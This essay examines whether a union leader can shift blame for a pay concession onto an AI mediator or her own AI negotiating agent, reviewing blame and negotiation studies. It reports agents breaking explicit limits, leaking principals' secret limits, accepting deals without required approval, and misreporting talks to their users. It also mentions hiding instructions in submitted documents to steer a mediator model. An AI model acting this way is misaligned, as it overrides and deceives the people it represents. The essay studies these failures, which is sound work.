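In the earlier illustration, members who saw the leader accept a neutral proposal put the probability that she was weak at 0.48, because 95% of weak leaders and 70% of firm ones would have accepted it. Suppose instead that the AI proposes 6% only after a leader has privately said she would take it, and that 95% of weak leaders say so but only 30% of firm ones. The probability then rises to 0.68, which leaves her no better off than if she had conceded directly.

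The second kind of instruction also has a drawback. An AI with no information about either side's limits may propose 7% when the employer would rather face a strike than pay it. Giving the AI more information about what the two sides will accept makes a deal more likely, but that deal then provides less cover.

### Second runs and rehearsals

LLMs usually give somewhat different answers to the same question. Hale and Gratch left their models on the default setting, which makes the wording of each message partly random. Such a mediator might propose 5.5%, 6% or 6.5% on different runs of the same dispute. If each were equally likely, an employer that secretly ran it three times would have a 70% chance of seeing 5.5% at least once, and could present that run as the mediator's opinion.

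Letting everyone ask for another run would be fairer but would weaken the excuse. Suppose that half of the firm leaders who are willing to accept 6% ask for a second run in the hope of 6.5%, and that only a tenth of the weak ones do. Members who see their leader accept the first proposal should then put the probability that she is weak at 0.62. She can no longer say that 6% was simply what the mediator proposed, because she could have asked for another run.

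The two sides can prevent this by agreeing beforehand to a single run that both witness. Rehearsal is harder to prevent. If the mediator uses a model that anyone can buy, the employer can write fifty versions of its opening statement, test each on its own copy of the model and submit the one that most often produces 5%. The union can do the same, but the side with more money and better engineers will probably do it better. Negotiators also try to impress human mediators, but they can't practise on an exact copy of one.

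A party could also hide instructions to the model in a document it submits, or take a more extreme position. Garcia Ayala and colleagues imagined an AI that displays each side's position on a screen and suggests a point between them. They recognised that it would treat a lawyer's bad-faith demand as sincere. If the employer's lawyer suddenly insisted on a pay freeze, an AI that splits the difference with the union's 8% would propose 4%, the employer's original offer. An experienced human mediator would probably ignore the demand for a freeze.

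### Who can read the logs

Each side can catch some of these tricks if it can read the AI's records, but a complete record includes the private chats. If the leader wrote in the first week that she would take 6%, a member who reads the log will conclude that the AI merely repeated her figure. An employer who reads it would learn her minimum and could use it next year.

A human mediator can keep a confidence by throwing away her notes, but the company that runs an AI mediator may store everything. *AI Mediation*, an article on a law journal's blog, warns that lawyers who enter privileged information into AI systems may breach the confidentiality of mediation, and that AI often can't identify which information is confidential.

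A sensible compromise would be to publish the AI's instructions and the data on comparable unions, but seal the private chats. Both sides could then check that nobody had tampered with the setup. Members who already distrust the leader would still wonder what she had typed. She can avoid that suspicion by telling the mediator only what she would say in public, but then the AI's proposal would again be based on a guess about what the employer and the union will accept.

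### A second opinion on 6%

Suppose the two sides take all these precautions. In January, they agree on the AI's instructions, ask a public mediation service to run it, and commit to a single run. In March, with the talks stuck at 8% and 4%, the AI compares the dispute with recent settlements and proposes 6%, giving two pages of reasons. Both sides accept privately. The union leader tells her members that the figure came from an independent system that the employer had also agreed to use, and that similar unions had settled for about the same.

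That is a respectable excuse, with the same advantages as a human mediator's proposal. But a member can now describe the dispute to a chatbot on his phone and may get 7% as a fair figure, while a shareholder might get 5%. A human mediator's opinion is harder to challenge this way because a second opinion takes longer to get.

The leader can answer that the employer agreed to consider one proposal from one system, under the supervision of a service that both sides trusted, and never agreed to follow the chatbot on a member's phone. This is a good answer, but it relies on the agreement and the service's reputation, and a human mediator from the same service could have given her both.

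## An AI agent as the one who concedes

A union leader can also blame a settlement of 6% on her own AI agent. "My agent gave that away" is a complaint about the agent's judgement, and it excuses her only if her audience believes three things:

1. The agent had discretion, because its mandate let it choose between different terms.
2. It used that discretion in a way she would not have.
3. The deal binds her anyway.

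If the agent had no discretion, it only delivered her decision. If it did what she would have done, the 6% shows what she was willing to accept. If she can cancel the deal but keeps it, she is making the concession herself.

### What agents give away

AI agents concede badly in experiments. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, model, warranty and service package. Each agent had its own randomly drawn priorities, which stood in for a principal's wishes. In some conditions, an agent also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each condition and scored the deals from 0 (no better for the agent than walking away) to 1 (the agent's ideal).

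Sellers who received the list did slightly worse than sellers who did not, although a good negotiator would use it to trade, giving up things that matter little to her for things that matter more. Sellers with the list scored 0.402 on average, compared with 0.446 for those without it, while the buyers they faced scored 0.719, compared with 0.650. Judging by the standard errors, the sellers' loss could be chance, but the buyers' gain probably isn't.

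The agents had understood the list, since their written reasoning usually named the other side's priorities correctly. But sellers moved towards what they thought the buyer wanted without getting much in return. When the two sides preferred different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior didn't get a higher price for it.

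The union leader wants to say something similar about her agent, that it had information that the employer wanted longer shifts but agreed to them without getting anything in return. A union also sells something, its members' labour, but nobody has tested whether an agent bargaining over pay behaves like one selling a car.

Some agents break explicit limits. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models trade vehicles, electronics and property with one another. The instructions required buyers to reject any price above their budget and sellers to reject any price below their wholesale cost. Depending on the model, buyers exceeded their budgets in 0.36% to 11.76% of cases, and sellers sold below cost in 0.31% to 7.91%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, had the worst rates, and all nine models are now old.

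In the same experiment, buyers with generous budgets bargained less hard. They tended to accept a price once it was within budget, and average discounts differed by nearly nine percentage points between the budget levels. Part of that gap may be automatic, because a buyer with a small budget can only buy at a large discount. Still, an agent that knows it is allowed to accept 6% might stop there even if the employer would have paid 7%.

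A more recent benchmark, *Faithful Delegates* (Liu, 2026), tests agents that negotiate for a principal and must keep the principal's secrets. Seventeen open-weight models (models that anyone can download) each negotiated 1,435 simulated disputes and sales, such as refunds, medical bills and rents. In 30% of the situations, the principal tightened the limit during the talks. Of the agreements that agents reached after such a change, 13% satisfied only the old limit. A leader who raised her minimum from 6% to 7% in the last week could therefore find that her agent had settled at 6%.

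The typical model accepted terms below its principal's limit in only about 3% of negotiations, though the worst did so in 26%. Agents revealed the limit to the other side much more often, in 2% to 80% of negotiations depending on the model. One internet customer's agent told the other side that she would settle for $165 but would complain to the authorities if she got less than $145, and she ended up with $145.

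Such a leak is a poor excuse for the union leader. If her agent tells the employer that it can't go below 6%, the mistake is the agent's, but the employer still learns that 6% was her own limit. The benchmark probably exaggerates the financial damage, because Liu programmed the other side to offer exactly the disclosed limit and stay there, whereas current AI counterparts often fail to exploit such a disclosure. The benchmark also left out the leading commercial models, which may be less likely to reveal a limit.

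Agents also bargain differently when their user is around. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games, from splitting $100 to selling a used car. In some runs, an agent received written information about its user and worked alone. In others, it could consult the user, played by another AI model, during the talks, and the user had to consent to the final deal.

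Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. They made 5.0 offers instead of 2.9, and in six of the seven games they gave up less with each offer. The gain depended on what the user told them. A user who replied only with phrases such as "I'll leave it to you" did not raise the payout, while one who gave advice only at the start raised it by 7.0%.

So a leader who didn't guide her agent can plausibly say that it conceded more than it would have with her guidance. Her members can reply that she should have guided it. Her guidance might also have helped less than the simulated user's, since that user was a capable model with no other task.

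These experiments compare agents with their instructions, with ideal scores or with other agents, but the members would want to know whether the agent did worse than their leader would have. The nearest available comparison suggests that agents don't do worse than people. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) used a game in which three players trade coloured chips that each values differently. Groups of people had achieved 53.7% of the possible joint gains in earlier research, and simulated groups of AI agents achieved 59.5%. These are gains for the whole group, so an individual agent may still have given too much away. But a leader who says her agent bargained worse than she would have can't assume that people will find this obvious.

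### Approving the deal is conceding

Suppose the agent provisionally accepts 6%, and the leader has until midnight to ratify the deal. If she ratifies it, she has conceded 6% herself, because she could have corrected any mistake the agent made.

The agent's acceptance does make refusing harder. Once the agent has accepted 6%, the employer is unlikely to offer 7%, and a strike would be against terms that the union's own agent had accepted. The leader can say that the agent left her with a worse choice, but this is only a partial excuse, since she still made the choice.

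The union leader has a better excuse if her agent misled her. Pan and colleagues found that agents misbehaved towards their own users in 14.3% of the games in which a user took part, mostly by misreporting the state of the talks. The rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. One agent urged its user to accept a deal because the seller would not lower the price, though the seller had never said so. Another told its user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system". If the union leader approved 6% because her agent had invented a final offer, she could prove it from the messages, but her members might still ask why she hadn't phoned the employer to check.

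The leader's excuse is stronger if she has no veto, because she could not have stopped the deal. But then the agent could accept 5%, or give up overtime pay that she would never have traded. The mandates in *Faithful Delegates* offer a compromise. The principal sets two thresholds, and the agent may accept offers above the higher one without asking, must refuse offers below the lower one, and must ask about those in between. The leader could let her agent accept 8% or more, require it to ask about offers of at least 6% but below 8%, and forbid anything lower.

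Under that mandate, a settlement at 6% is her concession only if the agent asked for her approval; otherwise it is the agent's. In Liu's tests, agents accepted a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations. Liu also tried a small program that blocks unauthorised acceptances, and it prevented nearly all of them in the one model tested. A sensible principal would install it, but her members could then assume that she had authorised every deal her agent signed.

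Most people seem to want a kind of control that would make it harder to blame the AI for a concession. In the chip game of *Choose Your Agent*, 243 people played three times, with a different kind of AI help each time. An "Advisor" recommended moves that the player could change or ignore, a "Coach" commented on moves the player had drafted, and a "Delegate" moved for the player, who could read its reasons but not veto its moves. Afterwards, 44% said they would choose the Advisor for another game, 21% no AI, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach.

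Yet only the Delegate seemed to help. Groups with access to it did better than groups without AI, though the result was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Players with an Advisor often changed or ignored good suggestions. One liked the Advisor because "I still have full control".

The players had no reason to want an excuse, because other players couldn't see who was using AI. If the union leader's members can see that an agent made the deal, she may be more willing to give up her veto than these players were. That willingness could make her look weak, as using any scapegoat can when weak leaders use it more than firm ones do.

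### Whether the deal binds her

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline tried to blame its chatbot. Jake Moffatt had booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022 after his grandmother died. The chatbot on the airline's website suggested that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but employees later told him that the airline didn't allow this.

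*A Word of Caution*, a note from the Canadian law firm McMillan, reports that the airline denied liability, arguing that the law should treat its chatbot as separate from the company and responsible for itself. The tribunal disagreed, finding that the airline owed the chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. The tribunal also held that customers need not check one part of a website against another, according to Business Law Today, which notes that the ruling was not a court decision.

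The union leader's excuse can survive the ruling, even though Air Canada blamed its machine and lost. The airline wanted to escape the consequences of what its chatbot had told Moffatt, while the union leader wants to accept the consequences of her agent's deal and deny only that she chose it. A law that holds her to the deal helps her, because she can tell the members that she had no way out.

*Moffatt* is only a little help, though, to a leader who wants to show that she must answer for her agent. The case concerned blame for harm, and the airline had to pay damages for careless information, which is different from having to honour a bargain its chatbot had struck. Because the airline was found careless, citing the case also invites the question of whether the leader took reasonable care with her agent, which is unwelcome if she plans to blame it.

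In common-law countries, an unauthorised bargain can generally bind a principal if the principal's own conduct gave the counterpart good reason to think that the agent had authority. Lawyers call this apparent authority, and how it applies to AI systems is still unsettled. If the employer had good reason to think that the union's agent could accept 6%, the leader might be bound by that figure even if she had privately told the agent to hold out for 8%. If the employer knew about that instruction, its claim would be much weaker. A principal who learns of an unauthorised deal and keeps its benefits normally ratifies it, so the leader can't keep the 6% for a year and still claim that the deal doesn't bind her.

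### An employer that believes the excuse

An employer that believes the union leader was firm and her agent soft will want to face the same agent again, which could hurt her. In a hypothetical example, the employer can offer 7% next year, which the union will accept, or hold out for 5%. If it holds out, it pays 5% if the union's side gives way, and otherwise faces a strike that costs it as much as a 9% rise. The employer will therefore expect holding out to cost less than offering 7% whenever it thinks the union's side is more likely than not to give way.

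In the earlier illustration, after a leader conceded directly, the employer thought there was a 0.67 chance that she was weak. If weak leaders give way and firm ones don't, the employer should hold out. If the employer fully believed an excuse, its estimate would return to 0.40, and it should offer 7% if she bargained for herself next year. But suppose the same agent bargains for her again, and the employer thinks there is a 0.90 chance that the agent will give way. The employer should then hold out even more confidently than if she had conceded in person, because its best choice depends on how likely the other side is to give way, whether that is due to the leader or the agent.

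So she has to replace the agent or change its instructions, and the employer has to know that she has. New instructions may not convince the employer. Cosentino and colleagues made agents write down what they would give and what they would ask for before each offer. When both sides knew each other's priorities, the share of talks that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. In Liu's benchmark, a checklist of an agent's duties made no significant difference to the one model that received it. Instructions from another research group reduced that model's breaches but also cut its agreement rate from 59% to 26%, which in pay talks could mean more strikes.

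Replacing the model is more promising, because models differ so much. In Liu's benchmark, the best model reached the right outcome without any breach in 75% of negotiations, and the worst in 6%. An employer that saw the union switch from a poor model to a good one would have reason to expect tougher bargaining. But the union's members would also learn from the switch that a better agent had been available all along.

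An AI agent that gives way under pressure can be a bigger liability for a union than a human representative who does. An employer has to wait for the next talks to try again with the human, but it can buy access to the agent's underlying model and practise on it straight away. Other unions that use the same model have the same weakness, and they may not have heard about the first union's bad deal. They remain exposed even if the first union's leader dismisses her agent.

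### Bargaining through an agent and against one

People may also concede less when they use an agent, because they have to write its instructions in advance. But an experiment done before LLM agents existed found that people were more generous through an agent. In *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) asked people to divide 20 lottery tickets with a stranger. People gave away 7.22 tickets on average when they programmed an agent to make the offer, compared with 6.39 when they made it themselves.

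People acting through an agent were also less willing to accept unfair offers. When a stranger offered them only two or three tickets, 39% accepted through an agent and 62% accepted in person. In a longer negotiation against a consistently tough opponent, they were less likely to concede or reach a deal when acting through an agent. De Melo and colleagues think that people follow norms of fairness more closely when they have to consider every possible offer beforehand. They found the same pattern when people without an agent wrote down their decisions in advance.

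These agents had no discretion and did exactly what their principals had specified, so nobody could have blamed them for a concession. But the finding is still a problem for the argument that agents make conceding easier. A leader writing a mandate in January may think that anything below 8% is an insult and say so. At midnight in March, with a strike starting in the morning, she would take 6%, but her agent would still have the instructions she wrote in January.

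People also treat the other side worse when an agent represents it. In the same ticket game, they offered 7.27 tickets to a person and 6.34 to an agent acting for a person. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) has since found a similar penalty in a much larger experiment, in which 2,234 Americans bargained in groups of three over 12 points. Any two players could agree on a division, even one that left the third with nothing. Each group played ten rounds.

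The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but every player was a person. In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round than those labelled human. They were left out of slightly more agreements, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the agreements they joined. When human-labelled players faced one opponent of each kind, they offered the human 3.33 points and the AI 2.39 in their opening proposals.

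The researchers told some groups that the AI players acted independently, and told others that the AI players made decisions for people who had delegated to them. The penalty was nearly the same in both cases, £0.160 per round for independent AI and £0.148 for delegated AI, though the experiment couldn't quite rule out a modest difference. If people had begrudged the AI players points only because a machine has no use for money, the penalty should have been smaller when the AI was deciding for a person.

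No player had to explain a concession, so this experiment doesn't show whether an AI agent can take the blame for one. It does show a disadvantage of using an agent. If employers treat AI agents as these players did, the leader's agent might face a lower opening offer than she would and settle for less even if it bargained just as well, leaving her with more to explain to her members. The penalty was larger when most players in the group were labeled human, so it might shrink as agents become common, though that comparison was exploratory.

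### A secret mandate of 6% and a published mandate of 8%

How well the excuse works in the pay dispute depends on what the leader wrote in the mandate and who can read it.

Suppose first that she demands 8% in public but secretly authorises her agent to accept 6% or more without consulting her. The employer opens at 4%, and after a week the agent settles at 6%. She tells her members that the agent gave away two points.

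The agent had discretion, and the deal probably binds her. But she had allowed the agent to do what it did, so the members will excuse her only if they think its instructions were tougher. They should doubt this even without seeing the mandate. Suppose that half of all leaders in her position secretly authorise 6%, and that their agents settle there 60% of the time. The other half insist on 8%, but their agents break that limit and settle at 6% in 3% of cases, which is roughly how often the typical model in Liu's benchmark broke a limit. Out of 200 such leaders, 60 get a 6% settlement that they authorised, and three get one that they did not. If all 63 say the agent broke its instructions, about one in twenty is telling the truth.

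A less reliable agent would make the story easier to believe. If agents broke their limits in 26% of cases, like the worst model in the benchmark, the share of leaders telling this story truthfully would rise to about three in ten. But the leader would then have to explain why she had trusted such an agent with the union's pay.

The employer may be even harder to convince, because the agent may have revealed that its limit was 6%. In that case, the employer knows she authorised the figure, whatever she tells her members, and can start from it in next year's talks.

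She could truthfully make a more modest claim, that she had let the agent settle anywhere between 6% and 8% and it came back with 6%. This is believable, given the evidence that agents make concessions without getting anything in return and bargain less hard when their limits are generous. She would be admitting that 6% was acceptable to her and claiming only that a better negotiator would have got more. Members who thought 6% was a betrayal would still be angry, but those who just wanted to know why she hadn't got 7% would have an answer.

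Now suppose she publishes the mandate instead, and it forbids the agent to accept less than 8%. An agent that follows the mandate will never bring back 6%. If the employer won't pay 8%, either the strike begins or she publicly changes the mandate, which is her own concession.

If the agent breaks the published mandate and accepts 6%, she has the best possible evidence that she didn't want the deal, because anyone can compare the mandate with the settlement. But the employer could read the mandate too, so it will struggle to argue that it thought the agent had authority to accept 6%. She can therefore probably reject the deal, and if she keeps it, her members will conclude that 6% suited her. She also can't plan on such a breach unless she deliberately picks an unreliable agent.

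She might do better with a published mandate that allows any settlement from 6% to 8% and gives her no veto, especially if every union in the industry uses the same one. The members would know that the agent had discretion and that the deal was binding, and they would learn little about her from a standard mandate. But the employer would also read the mandate, and would have no reason to offer more than 6% until it found out how hard the agent would bargain.

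## Whether observers accept that the AI is to blame

Whether the union leader blames an AI mediator or her own AI agent, she needs other people to shift some of the responsibility for the 6% from her to the machine. Experimenters have tested whether people do this, but almost always with decisions that were selfish or hurt somebody, and apparently never with a concession. The older experiments, which don't involve AI, show what people excuse when another person or chance made the decision.

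### When another person or chance decides

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) ran an experiment in which 20 points were divided among four players. The division could be equal, with 5 points each, or unfair, with 9 each for the first and second players and 1 each for the other two. The first player could choose the division or delegate the choice to the second, and one of the other two could then pay to take points away from other players. When the first player delegated and the second chose the unfair division, most of the punishment fell on the second, although both had gained the same 9 points. The prospect of escaping punishment was also a strong reason to delegate.

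Unlike a spokesperson, the second player had a real choice, since he could have given everyone 5. In *Shifting Blame?*, Garofalo and Rott ran a related game in which either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announced the division the decision-maker had chosen. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both of them more often and more heavily for an unfair division if the spokesperson announced it. A union leader whose agent merely delivers her decision might likewise do worse than if she had announced the 6% herself.

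Neither game involved a concession, because the recipients had to take what they were given. Sally Blount came closer to testing one in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (1995). She asked people for the smallest share of $10 they would accept, when refusing an offer meant getting nothing. Their average minimum was $2.91 if the offer came from the person who would keep the rest, $2.08 if it came from a disinterested third party, and $1.20 if it was set by chance.

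Accepting $2 out of $10 isn't quite the same as retreating from a stated demand, but it hurts the same pride. Blount's participants had no constituents, so the result covers only a negotiator's own willingness to accept poor terms, not what the negotiator's members or the employer will think. It also leaves open whether people would respond to an AI more as they do to chance or to a third party. An AI mediator, like chance, doesn't keep what the negotiator gives up, but it does weigh the case and could have proposed something else, as a third party does.

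### Failures that people forgive

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested a machine as the delegate. They gave 149 people ten logic puzzles and had each decide whether a stranger's bonus would depend on the participant's own answers or on a delegate's. For about half the participants, the delegate was another person in the session. For the rest, it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people did. The strangers could then raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 points, worth €4.

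On average, they added money even for decisions that lost them the bonus. They gave 8.53 points to someone whose own answer was wrong and 12.96 to someone whose algorithm was wrong, a significant difference (p = 0.041). In the comparison with a human delegate, they gave 7.29 for a person's own wrong answer and 8.26 for a delegate's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people, but their evidence for this is weak. They report no direct test of the machine against the human delegate, and judging by the spread of the answers, the gap between 12.96 and 8.26 could also be chance. People gave about 4 points more when the algorithm failed than when the decision-maker failed, but they also gave about 3 points more when the algorithm succeeded than when the decision-maker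 did. The difference after a success was not significant, but it suggests that some people may simply have approved of using the algorithm, whatever the outcome. The extra leniency after a failure was also small, worth 44 cents.

*The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2025) reports a larger survey, in which 1,098 Chinese citizens blamed the authorities less for an administrative error when an AI had made it. They were also more lenient when an AI had only assisted with the decision. This second result is more useful to a leader who accepts a mediator's proposal, because she makes the final decision herself.

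Punishment also fell in an experiment on advice, *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025). People could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset programme. Some first read advice written by GPT-4 or by a person. A separate group of 633 Americans then learned what advice each decision-maker had received and could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment. Each point they spent took three from the decision-maker.

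Observers spent 5.41 points on average to punish someone who had been selfish without any advice. They spent 4.33 if an AI had recommended being selfish and 4.35 if a person had. Advice from either reduced the punishment by about a fifth.

Advice could also increase punishment. People who kept everything after an AI had advised them to be generous received 6.03 points of punishment, more than those who had no advice. A union leader who settled for 6% after an AI mediator had proposed 7% could likewise expect harsher blame than if there had been no proposal.

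### Mistakes that remain the human's

A judge who follows an algorithm would seem to have a good case for blaming it. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, by Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, describes a judge who gives a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison. The driver then causes another crash that kills a pedestrian. The judge follows an algorithm's recommendation in some versions of the story and decides alone in others.

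In the first study, with about 2,800 Americans, people blamed a judge who had followed the algorithm slightly more than one who had decided alone, by about 9% of the scale. They also blamed the algorithm, but this didn't reduce the blame they put on the judge. Following a probation officer's advice didn't reduce it either. The second study, with 1,423 people, found no significant difference in blame between following the algorithm and deciding alone.

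One reason may be that people thought the judge had handed over work he was supposed to do himself. Those who said he should have relied more on his own judgement also blamed him more, and one respondent wrote that judges "hold the office". Ozer and colleagues warn that the statistical evidence for this explanation is not very robust. Still, the union's members could make the same complaint about a leader they elected to bargain for them.

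Ignoring the algorithm didn't always protect the judge from blame. When he released the driver against its advice, people with the most trust in experts blamed him about 33% more than those with the least. A union leader whose members trust experts might also be blamed more if she rejected an AI's proposal of 6% and then lost a strike.

Public bodies in the Netherlands, like the judge, did not reduce their blame by using an algorithm. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,483 people and found that respondents held public organisations to the same standard whether an algorithm or a human had discriminated. Respondents assigned more responsibility to an organisation that had developed the algorithm itself than to one that had used an outside developer.

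Working with an AI can even increase the human's share of responsibility. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people. Each study described a two-member bank team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants or assigning the wrong file numbers. Nothing in the descriptions indicated which member was at fault.

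People gave the human employee 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the other team member was an AI than when it was a human colleague, even when they imagined being the employee. In the study that examined why, a little under half of the effect was statistically associated with the belief that the AI had less autonomy than a person. The researchers did not preregister the studies, and nobody's money or job depended on the answers.

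### Why the results differ

These experiments gave the human different amounts of control, and they measured different things.

| Study | What went wrong | The human's part | What people decided | Result for the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feier and colleagues | A stranger lost a bonus | Handed the task to an algorithm | Pay | Slightly more lenient than for the human's own failure |
| Tao and colleagues | An administrative error | Was in charge of the service | Blame | Less blame than without AI |
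| Leib and colleagues | A selfish choice | Followed an AI's advice | Punishment, at a cost | A fifth less than without advice |
| Ozer and colleagues | A fatal crash | Followed an algorithm's advice | Blame | No less than without advice |
| Alon-Barkat and colleagues | Discrimination | Was in charge of the service | Responsibility | No less than for human discrimination |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Bad loans, discrimination or filing errors | Worked alongside an AI | Shares of responsibility | More than with a human colleague |

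The findings differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. Feier and colleagues compared someone who used a machine with someone who did the work alone, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared someone who had an AI partner with someone who had a human one. In one study by Nyilasy and colleagues, observers gave the employee 51 to 54 points out of 100 when the partner was human and about 65 when it was an AI, which left about 35 for the AI. Both results could be true if blaming an AI works better than having nobody to blame but worse than blaming a colleague.

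The results also depend on how people were asked to assign blame. A slider that divides 100 points between two parties forces people to blame the human more whenever they blame the machine less. Ozer and colleagues let people rate the judge and the algorithm separately, and many blamed both. Leib and colleagues used both a slider and real punishment. After people had followed selfish advice, observers assigned 37.8 out of 100 points of responsibility to a human adviser and 35.7 to an AI adviser, a small but significant difference. There was no such difference when observers spent their own money on punishment.

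For the union leader, the members' votes matter more than their opinions about responsibility. Ozer and colleagues asked how likely people were to vote for the judge, and found no effect of following the algorithm. In this case the excuse didn't help the judge, but the extra blame was too small to make people less likely to vote for him.

The seriousness of the outcome explains less than one might expect. Nyilasy and colleagues got much the same result for falsified financial information as for wrong file numbers, though people may be less willing to accept an excuse for a death than for a lost bonus. The kind of mistake may matter more. In the advice experiment, the AI had recommended the selfish behavior that people disliked. The judge's algorithm had recommended something reasonable that turned out badly, and people expected the judge to catch its errors.

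How much control the AI had also matters. The clearest test is Carro and Lagnado (2026), *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, in which about 160 people each read one of three stories about an AI that stole money by hacking bank accounts. In the first, a user ordered the AI to hack the accounts, and people rated the user's blame at 86.7 out of 100 and the AI's at 47.4. In the second, the user only asked the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking by itself. The user's rating was then 49.7 and the AI's was 73.7. In the third, the AI also chose the goal, and the ratings were almost the same as in the second.

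On these figures, a leader who told her agent to get the best deal it could has a much better excuse than one who told it to settle at 6%. But even the user who had asked for nothing illegal got almost 50 points, and that user had a better excuse than the first leader. Most people would expect an agent told to make money to do so legally, but they might expect an agent told to get the best deal it can to make concessions.

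An AI that gives the orders provides less cover. Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles, so that an AI told a person to hack the accounts and the person complied. Participants rated the person at about 87 for blame and the AI at about 57. The leader who accepts a mediator's 6% is more like this person than like the user whose AI acted alone. She could have refused, and the mediator had not even ordered her to accept.

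Observers also consider who built the AI. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had neglected to test the AI, people held the user less responsible but judged the AI about the same. They also blamed the user less when the story described the AI as a language model that planned the theft and a separate tool that carried it out. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the user's blame fell from 49.7 to 28.2. People seem to spread responsibility across all the parties the story names.

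This and the Dutch finding about in-house algorithms suggest that the union leader should use an outside developer's system, because her members would have fewer outsiders to blame if the union's own staff built the agent. But an outside developer can dispute the blame, and it may publish the instructions she gave its system.

National differences may explain some of the remaining disagreement between the surveys. The survey that found less blame for authorities using AI was done in China, and those that found no reduction were done in the Netherlands and the United States. Nobody has given the same story to people in all three countries, so the disagreement could equally come from differences between the stories.

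### Whether people seek the excuse

In the earlier illustration, an agent backfired when most of the leaders who used it were weak. So far, though, people don't seem to choose AI mainly to escape blame. In the puzzle experiment, 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants delegated mainly when they thought they had made many mistakes. They apparently didn't anticipate that the algorithm might protect them.

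Managers seem to prefer having a human to blame rather than an AI. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch asked experienced managers to forecast sales with advice from a marketing expert or an AI. The managers preferred to share responsibility with an expert they could plausibly blame, unless they thought the AI was socially competent. The researchers had expected managers to doubt that their superiors would accept that an AI was to blame.

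Dislike of algorithms can also outweigh the wish to avoid blame. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, asked 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany to make decisions about staff. Participants were somewhat more likely to leave dismissals than promotions to an algorithm, which is consistent with wanting to avoid an unpleasant responsibility. But this tendency depended on whether they had tested the algorithm beforehand and how much they trusted it, and their aversion to algorithms was the stronger influence.

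If few people use AI for cover, the union leader's members have slightly less reason to suspect that she did. That may change once more leaders have tried the excuse.

### Blame for harm and blame for conceding

A wrong loan decision harms someone, while members who object to a 6% settlement may have lost only pride or confidence that the leader was on their side. Results from cases of harm could therefore understate or overstate how well the excuse would work in the pay dispute.

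They could make it look weaker because people want somebody to punish when harm is done. That desire is hard to satisfy when a machine causes the harm, a problem the philosopher John Danaher calls a "retribution gap". Since people cannot usefully punish an algorithm, they may turn to the human involved. If nobody has suffered, they have less reason to look for a culprit and may accept the explanation that the figure came from a machine.

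The leader may also lose little credit by admitting that a machine negotiated the deal. In the puzzle experiment, people rewarded someone whose delegate succeeded about as well as someone who had succeeded alone. Members who are pleased with 6% might still thank the leader for it.

The employer mainly wants to predict next year's talks, so what caused the settlement matters more to it than whether a machine can deserve blame. When the AI in Carro and Lagnado's story chose to hack the accounts, people rated it at 79.5 for causing the theft and the user at 50.9. An employer that likewise attributed the settlement more to the agent than to the leader would learn less about the leader from the settlement, even if it thought blaming software was absurd.

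But there are stronger reasons to expect the excuse to do worse. In all these experiments, the researchers told participants what the AI had done, and participants had little reason to doubt it. The union's members would hear it from the leader herself. The experiments test whether people shift blame once they believe a machine was involved in a decision, but not whether they believe somebody who says so to excuse herself, or what happens when a rival in the union says she is lying.

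Another difficulty is that an excuse that works for an accident may fail when the person blaming the machine wanted the outcome. Nobody reading about the judge thinks he wanted the driver to kill someone. But the union leader privately wanted a deal at 6%, which is what her members and the employer are trying to find out. In the hacking story, the user lost most of the protection once people knew that the user had wanted the accounts hacked.

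The members also disagree about whether 6% was a mistake at all, whereas a wrong puzzle answer is wrong whoever gives it. Those who think 6% was fair don't need an excuse, while those who think it was a betrayal may see letting a machine bargain as part of the betrayal. The complaint that a judge should use his own judgement would then apply more strongly to a leader whose job is to fight for her side.

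Members who accept that the AI chose the figure may treat the leader somewhat more leniently, perhaps about as leniently as if a human had advised her. These experiments give no reason to expect the excuse to work on members who suspect that she wanted 6% all along.

### The "mutant algorithm"

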